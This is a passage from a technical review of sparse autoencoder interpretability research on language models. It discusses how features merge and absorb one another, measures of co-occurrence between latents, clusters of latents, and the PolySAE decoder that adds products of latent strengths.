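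A smaller dictionary doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *Broken Latents*, a tied autoencoder with five latents had to represent 20 features. When all the features were independent, it learned the five that mattered most for reconstruction. When two of those five could occur only alongside another feature that had no latent, their latents each absorbed part of that feature. Even an autoencoder with a single latent mixed a general feature with its two specific ones. This mixing comes from minimizing reconstruction error rather than from sparsity, since a latent that covers several correlated features reduces that error more. Matryoshka autoencoders may have the same problem because they rely on a small inner dictionary to learn general features cleanly, although it may be milder when the general feature often occurs on its own.

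### What larger dictionaries add

If these toy results carry over, a larger autoencoder should contain merged versions of a smaller one's latents as well as features that the smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this with stitching, which moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Because the decoder is additive, each new latent's contribution is simply added to the sum. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is "novel" and carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the sum now includes it twice. Such a latent is called a "reconstruction" latent and has to replace its counterparts in the smaller autoencoder.

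The study covered eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the study sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller autoencoder. Those below a cutoff, 0.7 for GPT-2, counted as novel latents, and the rest as reconstruction latents. The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the smallest autoencoder, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these to the smallest autoencoder lowered its squared error by almost 10%. Swapping in the reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents. When two autoencoders were the same size, 94% of latents had a close counterpart in the other, so the differences between sizes are not just random variation between training runs.

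Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller autoencoder, as expected from feature splitting. But others resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, as expected from merging. In the study's illustration, a larger autoencoder has one latent for blue squares, while a smaller one activates separate latents for "blue" and "square".

Meta-SAEs, the second-level autoencoders that split decoder directions into parts, give more direct evidence. The Albert Einstein latent had plausible parts such as science and "German", but also words starting with a capital E. A rugby latent split into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland and words starting with R. To test whether such lists were informative, the study gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates.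 It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of small ordinary autoencoders. Replacing them with the nearest ordinary latents and retraining the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly.

A compound's direction can be roughly a sum of other directions whether or not the network adds something specific to the compound. If training has merely merged two features that often occur together, the compound's direction is exactly their diagonal, and the parts account for all of it. In that case the network's activation was already a plain sum, and the latent exists only because of the sparsity penalty. If the network does add something specific, the parts account for only part of the direction. In the toy case of Starbucks, with activation $(1,1,1)$, the star and coffee directions account for two thirds of the squared length, and the brand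 component accounts for the other third. Finding a compound latent is therefore not evidence that the network combines the concepts in a non-additive way, and a latent whose direction is fully a sum suggests that it combines them additively.

The measured 55% of the variance, with about four parts per latent, is far from either extreme. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, so there is real shared structure. But 55% is an average over tens of thousands of latents, and it doesn't show which of them are mere mergers. The list for Einstein also includes a capital E, which is true of the token but isn't part of the concept of Einstein, and this suggests caution about the word "composition".

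### Training against decomposable latents

If merged latents have directions that are easy to rebuild from others, training could penalise exactly that. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the main autoencoder and a meta-SAE together. The meta-SAE tries to reconstruct each decoder direction $d_i$ from a few shared pieces, giving $\hat{d}_i$, and the main autoencoder pays a penalty when it succeeds:

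$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is close to 1 when the reconstruction is nearly perfect and close to 0 when it is poor, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it falls as the error grows. Training alternates between the two autoencoders. The main one moves its directions toward ones that the meta-SAE reconstructs less well, and then the meta-SAE is updated to fit the new directions.

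Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large with 20,480 latents and compared the best of nine settings with an identical autoencoder trained alone. The average correlation between the on/off patterns of two latents, ignoring its sign, was 7.5% lower. Descriptions of the latents were slightly more reliable, but reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. A judge model's score for telling real examples from altered ones rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest penalty, the correlations were 2.6% to 3.8% higher than with no penalty, so the effect does not simply grow with the penalty, as the paper claims it does.

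It is less clear that the method decomposes compounds, because the detailed examples are all words with several senses. One latent for "too" became two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too", and one latent for "let" became three. A latent that mixes senses responds to any one of them, while a compound latent responds to concepts that occur together. Splitting "too" by sense produces narrower latents, but decomposing the Einstein latent would mean activating several broader latents together. Those latents would tend to become more correlated, so a lower average correlation is an odd sign of success if the aim is to decompose compounds. Levinson also grants that representing Einstein may be a good use of a latent.

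### Counting bits instead of latents

A different remedy is to change what training counts as simple. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the code as a message from which someone else has to rebuild the activation, and prefer the autoencoder with the shortest message at a given accuracy. The length per token is at most roughly

$$\text{bits} \lesssim L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

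where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to say which of the $D$ latents it belongs to. L0 alone treats a larger dictionary as free, but here it makes every active latent more expensive to name. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the message takes 1,405 bits. Doubling the dictionary would add 65 bits, so it would have to remove about three active latents to pay for itself. Sending GPT-2's activation directly would take 5,376 bits. An autoencoder with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active latent, but by the same formula the message would still take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the ordinary autoencoder, since it is the only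 one of the three that loses information.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to the simplest compound, two on/off features A and B with an optional third latent for "A and B". The third latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the message only if A and B are correlated strongly enough. In the table, A and B are each present in 20% of inputs. Each cell compares using two latents with using three, and the bit counts cover only which latents are on.

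| Both present in | L0 | L1 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of inputs (independent) | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 1.44 → 1.51 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 1.44 → 1.41 |
| 15% of inputs | 0.40 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 1.44 → 1.18 |

The top row has the same frequencies as the independent features in *Broken Latents*. Both sparsity measures favour the combination latent that the autoencoder learned there, while description length favours leaving it out. Description length would still favour a latent for a compound such as Starbucks if its parts often occur together. Merging features only when their combination is common enough is much more sensible than merging them whenever there is room, but it still depends only on frequency and not on meaning.

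The messages differ in length only because the calculation describes each latent separately. It does this to meet a requirement that Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity, which says that the explanation of a whole code should be roughly the sum of the explanations of its latents. People can't keep track of every pair of latents in a dictionary of thousands, so they need to understand each one without checking the others. An additive decoder meets the requirement, but decoders that mix latents nonlinearly do not. Some tree-shaped designs, in which a specific latent can be active only if the more general latent above it is active, also meet it. On this argument, an explanation must be additive to be readable, whereas Koromilas and colleagues see additivity as a limit on what an explanation can express.

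Absorption shows that an additive decoder isn't enough to make each latent interpretable on its own. The latents contribute separately to the reconstruction, but their meanings depend on one another through the encoder. When the "starts with S" latent is inactive, a reader has to check "short" and every other latent that may have absorbed the letter before concluding that the token doesn't start with S.

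Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments or blurred patterns. An autoencoder of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging evidence that the criterion can favour reusable parts, but we already know that digits are made of strokes, and nobody has a comparable list of correct parts for the concepts in a language model.

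### One latent or several for "yellow crown"

Images with detailed labels offer a partial substitute. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as the colour of each body part, and everyday scenes labelled for objects. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for latents that were active on exactly the images with a given label. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than the best single latent.

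They suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share one latent for yellow, with other latents supplying the body part. This is only an illustration, and their matching method is not suited to detecting such sharing because it counts a group as active if any of its latents is active. A group made of a "yellow" latent and a "crown" latent would respond to yellow throats and to crowns of every colour, so it would score badly. A group of narrow latents, each covering some of the yellow-crowned birds, would score well. The advantage of groups is thus better evidence of feature splitting than of shared parts. A test for sharing would have to count the group as active only when the yellow and crown latents are both active.

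One of their examples does suggest a shared colour latent. The latents matched to orange upperparts responded most strongly to birds with orange plumage, but three of the top four were orange on their underparts, so the latents seemed to represent the colour without its location.

Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's outputs for the bird photographs, the match with the labels kept improving up to a size of 2,048 latents, while the response to edited images peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Compound latents could produce this pattern. If one kind of bird always has a yellow crown, a latent for that kind would match the label "yellow crown" in ordinary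 photographs, but it need not respond when only the crown changes. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

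## Telling co-occurrence from composition

An inactive latent is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a part, because a compound latent may be active in its place. Two active latents are just as easy to misread. "Star" and "coffee" latents can be active at the same token even if the network hasn't combined the two concepts, since latents fire together for many reasons. The usual scores for joint activity also depend heavily on how common the latents are.

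### Counting joint activity

Researchers measure co-occurrence by running text through a model and counting, for each pair of latents, the tokens that activate both, only one, or neither. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compares five scores that summarise these counts. The table below applies four of them, and two other scores, to four invented pairs of latents in a sample of 10,000 tokens. It omits the fifth, the Dice score, which always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.

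| | Common, unrelated | Rare, unrelated | Rare, related | Rare one inside a common one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens activating each latent | 7,500 and 7,500 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 2,000 and 100 |
| Tokens activating both | 5,625 | 1 | 75 | 100 |
| Joint count expected by chance | 5,625 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Jaccard (both ÷ at least one) | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Overlap (both ÷ count of the rarer latent) | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
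| Simple matching (share of tokens where the two agree) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| Covariance (joint rate − product of the two rates) | 0 | 0 | 0.0074 | 0.0080 |
| Phi (covariance ÷ the two standard deviations) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Log odds ratio | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | infinite |

The Jaccard score is 0.60 for two common but unrelated latents and also for two rare latents that are usually active together. Simple matching is close to 1 for any two rare latents, because both are inactive at almost every token. Covariance and phi are zero for unrelated pairs at any frequency, but frequency still limits how large they can be. Two latents that are always active together have a covariance of 0.25 if they are active at half of all tokens and 0.0099 if they are active at 1%. Koromilas and colleagues report that co-occurrence frequency has a correlation of 0.82 with the covariance of ordinary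 latents and 0.06 with their decoder's interactions. The effect of frequency on covariance may explain part of the 0.82. Phi can reach 1 only when both latents are equally common, so it is 0.20 in the last column even though the rare latent is never active without the common one.

Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether two species tend to share sites. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, recommend the log odds ratio:

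$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of finding the second species where the first is present, and $p_2$ is the probability of finding it where the first is absent. The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. A study of plants on 16 Italian islands used Jaccard scores and found that communities on isolated islands were more stable over time. When Mainali and colleagues reanalysed the data with $\alpha$, they found the opposite. *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a later paper about software for computing $\alpha$, notes that a Jaccard score of 0.6 can occur even when the association is strongly negative.

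Measuring co-occurrence between rare latents also requires a lot of text. Two unrelated latents that are each active at one token in 10,000 should be active together about once in 100 million tokens, so a joint count of zero doesn't show that they co-occur less often than chance. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which compares latents in neighbouring layers, uses 10 million tokens and treats ten or fewer joint activations as zero.

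### Why latents fire together

A shared topic is enough to make two latents co-occur, especially when the counting window is wide. Li and colleagues counted two latents of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. When they sorted the latents into two groups by these counts, one group was most active in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three groups, the prose latents split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Latents that co-occurred also tended to have similar decoder directions, so a pair can score highly on both co-occurrence and decoder similarity merely because its concepts appear in the same kind of document.

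One concept may also imply another, as "Labrador" implies "dog". *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which the specific latents all co-occur with a general one but rarely with each other. Absorption hides some of these relationships because the general latent stays inactive when a specific one is active.

An ambiguous word can activate a latent for each of its readings. The readings are then alternatives, and the network may not have combined them.

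Several latents may cover a single feature that varies along a line or a curve. If one latent responds most strongly to two o'clock and another to three o'clock, both may be active at half past two, even though that time is not a compound of the other two.

Finally, decoder directions may overlap. Suppose two latents have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and subtracts 0.2. An activation of $(1, 0)$ contains only the first feature, but both latents are active, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.4. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that standard autoencoders favour directions at right angles because they compare all latents with the activation at once. Its alternative, based on matching pursuit, selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, so it can handle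 closely aligned directions that are not active together.

Near-duplicate latents are the extreme case. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found about 1,700 latents in an autoencoder for the image model CLIP that had a Jaccard score above 0.5 with their closest sibling (another latent placed under the same general latent). The paper describes these latents as potentially redundant, but notes that redundant latents are hard to distinguish automatically from very similar ones.

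Frequent co-occurrence can also affect which latents an autoencoder learns. In tests on synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that its training method clearly recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level. Latents with a high joint count may therefore be mixtures of features.

### Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that are active at the same token. They used autoencoders of several sizes for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and for GPT-2 they ignored activations below 1.5. They computed the Jaccard score of every pair of latents and linked the latents in a graph, weighting each link by its score. They then removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. For each group they studied, they collected text that activated its latents and plotted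 the activations to see whether similar uses of a word appeared near each other.

Most latents were isolated, and a small fraction formed clusters. Many pairs co-occurred less often than expected by chance, and some more often. As the autoencoders grew, pairs that co-occurred more often than chance became less common and the clusters became smaller. The proportion of latents in clusters also fell, though it eventually levelled off. These proportions depend on the limit of 200, which determines which links are kept.

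The raw co-occurrence rate should fall by chance alone as the dictionary grows. The number of active GPT-2 latents per token levels off at around 30, so quadrupling the dictionary cuts the average latent's frequency to a quarter and the chance rate for an average pair to a sixteenth. The decline in excess pairs is more informative. Clarke and colleagues find it reassuring because it suggests that latents in large autoencoders can be interpreted one at a time. But they also point out that a small autoencoder might have to use "red" and "circle" together where a larger one has a latent for "red circle". In that case the cluster disappears because the larger autoencoder has merged the parts, and we can't tell from either autoencoder how the network represents red circles.

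Their main example of composition is a cluster in Gemma 2 2B that is active at the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One latent, best described as "one of", is active throughout. Others respond to "some of" or "all of", and both kinds are active for phrases with meanings in between. When "some of" is stronger, the phrase tends to be "many of", and when "all of" is stronger, it tends to be "almost all of". The meaning of a mixture can therefore be predicted from which latents are active and how strongly.

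It is less clear that this is composition. "Most of" lies between "some of" and "all of" on a scale of quantity, just as half past two lies between two o'clock and three o'clock. Two latents that cover different parts of one scale would produce the same mixtures. The pattern also depends on the autoencoder. Clarke and colleagues used one with about 80 active latents per token. In another for the same layer, with about 22, they found a similar cluster with much more distinct categories. The network was the same in both cases, so at least some of the mixing comes from how the autoencoder divides up the activation.

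A cluster of five GPT-2 latents is ambiguous in the same way. It responds to the random characters at the end of shortened social-media links, and most of its latents are active over different stretches of the string. Together, the latents may indicate how far into the link a character is, although Clarke and colleagues had not yet tested how accurately anyone could recover the position from them. They add that a larger autoencoder might give each position its own latent, and that the cluster "may not reflect composition in the underlying LM at all".

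Clarke and colleagues' main example of ambiguity is the word "how" in GPT-2. Different latents respond to "how" when it introduces a question ("How did you guys meet?"), a degree ("how difficult this issue is") or a manner ("how doctors can ethically use"). Clear cases mostly activate the latents for one use, while a fragment such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activates latents for both. A Gemma cluster similarly separates possessives by whether the owner is a named person or group, a generic person or an object. Clarke and colleagues suggest that mixed activations could measure the model's uncertainty about a word's meaning. One could test this by checking whether the mixture predicts how the model divides its probability between continuations that fit each reading.

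In an online discussion, Clarke suggested that composition tends to produce a graph shaped like a hub with spokes, such as the "one of" latent linked to the latents for other quantities, while in ambiguous cases nearly every latent is linked to every other. Clarke also gave a counterexample, the link-position cluster, which looked compositional but had no hub.

A more basic problem with using a hub as evidence of composition is that a general concept with several specific ones under it should give the same shape. For example, "dog" co-occurs with every breed, but the breeds rarely co-occur with one another. A feature that varies along a line should instead give a chain, in which only neighbours are linked. So the graph may help choose between some explanations, but a hub alone can't distinguish composition from implication. The links also depend on the cut-off.

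The absence of a link is also inconclusive. In the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, latents for number words such as "two" and "three" form a cluster that excludes the latent for "one". Yet the direction of the "one" latent is closer than theirs to the direction of a linear probe for number words. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption explains why "one" is missing from the cluster.

### Is the whole set of active latents stable?

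Clusters cover only a few latents at a time. Bolik and colleagues instead treat all the active latents together as a description of the input and ask whether that description behaves consistently. They use autoencoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The sets do carry information. When the researchers grouped 30,000 short texts by how many latents their tokens shared, many groups had an obvious subject, such as political conferences. But the sets matched human categories no more reliably than the original activations did. For one autoencoder on the smallest Gemma model, the best agreement between clusters and human categories such as "bird" was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the activations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sets also did not reflect which members of a category people find more typical,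 such as a robin over a penguin for birds.

Latents are much less stable when a phrase becomes more specific. When compatible adjectives were added to a noun, typically 20% to 60% of the latents active for the bare noun were inactive for the longer phrase. With one adjective, this share rose through the layers to about 50%. The first adjective usually accounted for most of the change.

The network may have kept what those latents represented. Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's autoencoder to the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, they found that about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer for the same phrase. About 80% of these now had encoder values near the activation threshold at the noun, rather than strongly negative ones. In Mistral 7B, nearly all the values were negative.

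Overlap between directions could account for some of the loss. When the researchers added random combinations of latent directions to the activation for the bare noun, the losses were similar in some layers but did not show the same increase with depth. The researchers also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because they saw similar trends in Matryoshka autoencoders, which should reduce absorption. That comparison is weak because the Gemma models had only Matryoshka autoencoders and the other models had none. TopK selection in the GPT-2 autoencoders also made some loss unavoidable whenever an adjective activated new latents.

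The adjective test also changes the sentence's structure along with the concept. Going from "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" moves the noun one position later and puts an adjective before it instead of an article. The large effect of the first adjective suggests that this structural change accounts for part of the loss. Replacing "yellow" with "red" would be a useful comparison because it would keep the structure and the noun's position the same.

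### Tests that could separate the causes

Researchers can rule out some explanations that ordinary text leaves open by using controlled phrases that keep the same words but change the relation between them. "Chocolate milk" is a drink and "milk chocolate" is a sweet, but a latent for milk and another for chocolate might be active for both. Researchers could compare the codes at a later token that both sentences share, such as the full stop. If the same latents were active at the same strengths, the code at that token would not distinguish the two relations. If the codes differed, comparing "milk and chocolate" with "chocolate and milk" would show how much of the difference came from word order alone. This test can establish that a code distinguishes the relations, but not that the network builds them by a reusable rule, because the network might have learned each phrase separately.

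A two-by-two design tests for reusable parts by varying each part independently, as in "yellow shovel", "yellow car", "red shovel" and "red car". Each colour appears equally often with each object, so a shared topic can't tie one colour to one object. A latent that is active for both yellow phrases and neither red one behaves like a reusable part, while a latent that is active only for "yellow shovel" behaves like a compound latent. The second difference of the activations shows whether the effects of colour and object are additive. Researchers could get stronger evidence of a rule by using many colours and objects, estimating the parts from some combinations and predicting the activations for the rest.

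The days of the week in ordinary text come close to this design. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Monday" with and without a space before it. Clarke and colleagues found a latent for each day and another that activates with it when the space is missing. Examined alone, this extra latent looked like a duplicate of the "Tuesday" latent. It meets the requirement of reuse better than the "some of" example does, because it combines with all seven days. But the months have a different latent for the missing space in the same layer, so the reuse doesn't extend from days to months in this autoencoder.

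Some concepts don't fit a two-by-two design. Every Labrador is a dog, so researchers can't vary "Labrador" and "dog" independently. Similarly, no established brand keeps the "star" of Starbucks and replaces only the coffee.

To test whether one latent is active only because its direction overlaps with another's, researchers can subtract the other latent's contribution from the activation and run the encoder again. In the earlier example with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation is $(1, 0)$ when only the first feature is present. Subtracting the first latent's contribution leaves $(0.2, 0)$, and the second latent switches off. If both features are present, the activation is $(1.6, 0.8)$ and both latents have a strength of 1.4. Subtracting the first latent's contribution then leaves $(0.2, 0.8)$, and the second latent stays on at 0.56.

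Researchers can also change one part and observe the model's output. Removing the missing-space latent's contribution at "Monday" should make the model treat the token more like the version with a space, but still as Monday. That result would be evidence that later layers use the two properties separately. It would not show that the network had composed them, because two unrelated concepts that share a token could respond in the same way.

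## Adding products of latents to the decoder

When two latents are active at the same token, an additive decoder adds their two vectors and nothing else. PolySAE, the autoencoder that Koromilas and colleagues propose, also adds a vector for the pair, scaled by the product of the two strengths. It does the same for every three latents that are active together. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + y_1 + \lambda_2\, y_2 + \lambda_3\, y_3$$

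Here $y_1$ is a weighted sum of decoder directions, as before, while $y_2$ contains products of two strengths and $y_3$ products of three. The learned numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ scale $y_2$ and $y_3$. If both are zero, the model is a standard autoencoder. They start at −0.5 and 0.5, so the interactions are present from the first training step.

The encoder keeps its standard form, with one optional change. Before TopK selection, the training algorithm can multiply each latent's value by the length of the decoder's output when only that latent is active, at strength 1, so that selection favours latents that add more to the reconstruction. It divides by the same number after selection. In PolySAE, the scaled value only approximates a latent's contribution, because the contribution no longer grows in proportion to the latent's strength.

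Engineers already use decoders of this kind to compress physical simulations. *Operator inference for non-intrusive model reduction with quadratic manifolds* (2022) reduces each state of a simulation to a few coordinates with a linear projection, then rebuilds the state from the coordinates and their products. *Operator Inference Aware Quadratic Manifolds with Isotropic Reduced Coordinates* (2025) notes that adding these products can give a lower reconstruction error than a linear decoder, even if the encoder stays linear. However, these methods use few coordinates, while a sparse autoencoder has thousands of latents.

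### Why the pairs have to share parameters

In GPT-2 Small, where a vector has 768 numbers, giving each of the 134 million pairs of latents its own vector would take about 103 billion numbers, roughly 4,100 times as many as the standard autoencoder has. Triples would need another 733 billion vectors. Koromilas and colleagues also expect a decoder with that many parameters to overfit. With 64 active latents, a single token activates only 2,016 of the 134 million pairs.

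PolySAE instead computes the interactions from a short summary of the code. A matrix $U$, with one row for each latent and $R_1$ columns, turns the code into $R_1$ coordinates:

$$p_r = \sum_i U_{ir}\, z_i$$

The decoder then squares the first $R_2$ coordinates for the quadratic part and cubes the first $R_3$ for the cubic part. Each part has its own matrix for mapping the results back to activation space. If $c^{(k)}_r$ is column $r$ of the matrix $C^{(k)}$, then

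$$y_1 = \sum_{r=1}^{R_1} p_r\, c^{(1)}_r, \qquad y_2 = \sum_{r=1}^{R_2} p_r^2\, c^{(2)}_r, \qquad y_3 = \sum_{r=1}^{R_3} p_r^3\, c^{(3)}_r$$

For GPT-2 Small, $R_1$ is 768 and both $R_2$ and $R_3$ are 64. The quadratic and cubic parts therefore depend on the code only through 64 numbers.

### The vector for one pair

Products appear because squaring a sum multiplies its terms together. With two active latents,

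$$p_r^2 = U_{1r}^2 z_1^2 + 2\,U_{1r}U_{2r}\, z_1 z_2 + U_{2r}^2 z_2^2$$

Collecting the terms for latents $i$ and $j$ over all the squared coordinates gives the pair's vector:

$$b_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R_2} U_{ir}\, U_{jr}\, c^{(2)}_r, \qquad y_2 = \sum_i z_i^2\, b_{ii} + 2 \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij}$$

To find the vector for a pair, we multiply the two latents' rows of $U$ entry by entry and use the products as weights on the columns of $C^{(2)}$. The factor of 2 comes from counting each pair twice, as $(i, j)$ and as $(j, i)$. *Interpretable and flexible non-intrusive reduced-order models using reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) removes the same redundancy from a quadratic decoder by listing each pair once.

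The formula for $y_2$ also contains a term in each latent's own square, $z_i^2 b_{ii}$, which makes the latent's contribution quadratic in its strength rather than linear. This term does not depend on which other latents are active, so it is not an interaction term.

The earlier Starbucks example, in which the brand adds $(0,0,1)$ to star $(1,0,0)$ and coffee $(0,1,0)$, shows why the squares matter. Let $\lambda_2 = 1$, leave out the cubic part and the decoder constant, and give $U$ these rows:

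| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coffee | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Suppose first that the decoder squares only column 1 and that $c^{(2)}_1 = (0,0,1)$. The pair's vector is $0.71 \times 0.71 \times (0,0,1) = (0,0,0.5)$, and doubling it gives the desired brand component. But star and coffee each also produce a square term of $(0,0,0.5)$ on their own. The linear part can cancel these terms with the directions $(1,0,-0.5)$ for star and $(0,1,-0.5)$ for coffee.

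| Strengths of star and coffee | Linear part | Quadratic part | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0 and 1 | (0, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 and 0 | (2, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |

The first three rows are exactly right, but the cancellation works at only one strength. In the last row, a strong star latent produces a brand component without any coffee. This happens because the squared coordinate depends only on the sum of the two strengths, so a star at strength 2 has the same effect on it as star and coffee at strength 1 each.

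Squaring both columns solves this problem. With $c^{(2)}_1 = (0,0,0.5)$ and $c^{(2)}_2 = (0,0,-0.5)$, the square terms cancel and the quadratic part becomes $(0,0,1)$ times the product of the strengths. The linear directions can then be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ again. A product of two latents without square terms uses two squared coordinates. If pairs did not share coordinates, the 64 available in GPT-2 Small would be enough for 32 pairs.

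The cubic part works in the same way but adds a complication. Cubing a coordinate gives products of three different latents, and it also gives products such as $z_1^2 z_2$. So the cubic part affects pairs too. With no other latents active, the joint effect of latents 1 and 2 is

$$2\lambda_2\, z_1 z_2\, b_{12} + 3\lambda_3 \left(z_1^2 z_2\, g_{112} + z_1 z_2^2\, g_{122}\right)$$

where $g_{ijk} = \sum_r U_{ir}U_{jr}U_{kr}\, c^{(3)}_r$. The pair vector $b_{12}$ alone does not determine how two latents interact, particularly at high strengths. Doubling the whole code multiplies $y_1$ by 2, $y_2$ by 4 and $y_3$ by 8.

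### A latent no longer has one direction

In PolySAE, a small increase in latent $i$ moves the reconstruction along

$$a_i + 2\lambda_2 \sum_j z_j\, b_{ij} + 3\lambda_3 \sum_{j,k} z_j z_k\, g_{ijk}$$

where $a_i$ is the latent's direction in the linear part. In the version of the example with two squared columns, the star latent's direction is $(1,0,0)$ when coffee is inactive and $(1,0,1)$ when coffee has strength 1.

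Product terms make it harder to say how much each latent contributes. When both latents have strength 1, removing star takes away $(1,0,1)$ and removing coffee takes away $(0,1,1)$. These add up to $(1,1,2)$, but the reconstruction is $(1,1,1)$. The sum counts the shared brand component twice because removing either latent deletes it. Any way of dividing that component between the two latents is a convention.

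At a typical token, the quadratic part is the sum of 2,016 pair terms and 64 square terms. To find out why the decoder added a particular component, a reader may have to check many of these terms. The independent additivity requirement of Ayonrinde and colleagues rules out this kind of dependence.

The same calculation can also be described without pairs, by treating each squared coordinate as an extra latent with strength $p_r^2$ and a fixed direction, $c^{(2)}_r$. PolySAE for GPT-2 Small is then an additive decoder with 64 more latents for the squares and 64 more for the cubes, all computed from the code. These extra latents are not sparse, since a weighted sum of 64 active strengths will rarely be exactly zero. Someone could try to interpret these 128 quantities directly instead of the 134 million pairs.

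### What the pair vectors have in common

Every pair vector is a combination of the same $R_2$ columns of $C^{(2)}$. In GPT-2 Small, all 134 million pair vectors therefore lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, while the residual stream has 768. *Approximation Bounds for Model Reduction on Polynomially Mapped Manifolds* (2023) proves more generally that the outputs of a polynomial decoder lie in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are distinct products. PolySAE has a much lower limit because it maps back only 64 squares.

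The pair vectors can still point in many different directions within this space, but they are not independent. Given the other latents' rows of $U$ and the shared columns, the 64 numbers in a latent's row determine its pair vectors with all 16,383 other latents. Changing the row for "star" to improve its pair vector with "coffee" will generally change its pair vectors with the other latents too.

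Koromilas and colleagues describe the capacity for compositions by multiplying the number of pairs by $R_2$ and the number of triples by $R_3$. For GPT-2 Small, this comes to about 47 trillion. The figure counts the places where an interaction can occur. It greatly overstates how many different interactions the decoder can learn, because they all share about 13 million parameters.

The pair vector is also symmetric, because $b_{ij} = b_{ji}$, so the product of two latents, like their sum, contains no information about which latent plays which role. Koromilas and colleagues nevertheless write, in their summary for a general audience, that PolySAE "lets concepts multiply and bind together".

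### Keeping the columns at right angles

Koromilas and colleagues require the columns of $U$ to be orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. This prevents several columns from ending up with nearly the same direction. After a training step the columns are no longer exactly orthonormal, so the algorithm corrects them after every step with a QR decomposition.

The decomposition factors the updated matrix as $QR$, where $Q$ has orthonormal columns and $R$ is triangular, and training continues with $Q$. In effect, it rescales the first column to length 1, removes the second column's component along the first, rescales the second, and so on. For example, if a training step changes the columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0.1)$ and $(0.2,1)$, the decomposition replaces them with $(0.995,0.100)$ and $(-0.100,0.995)$.

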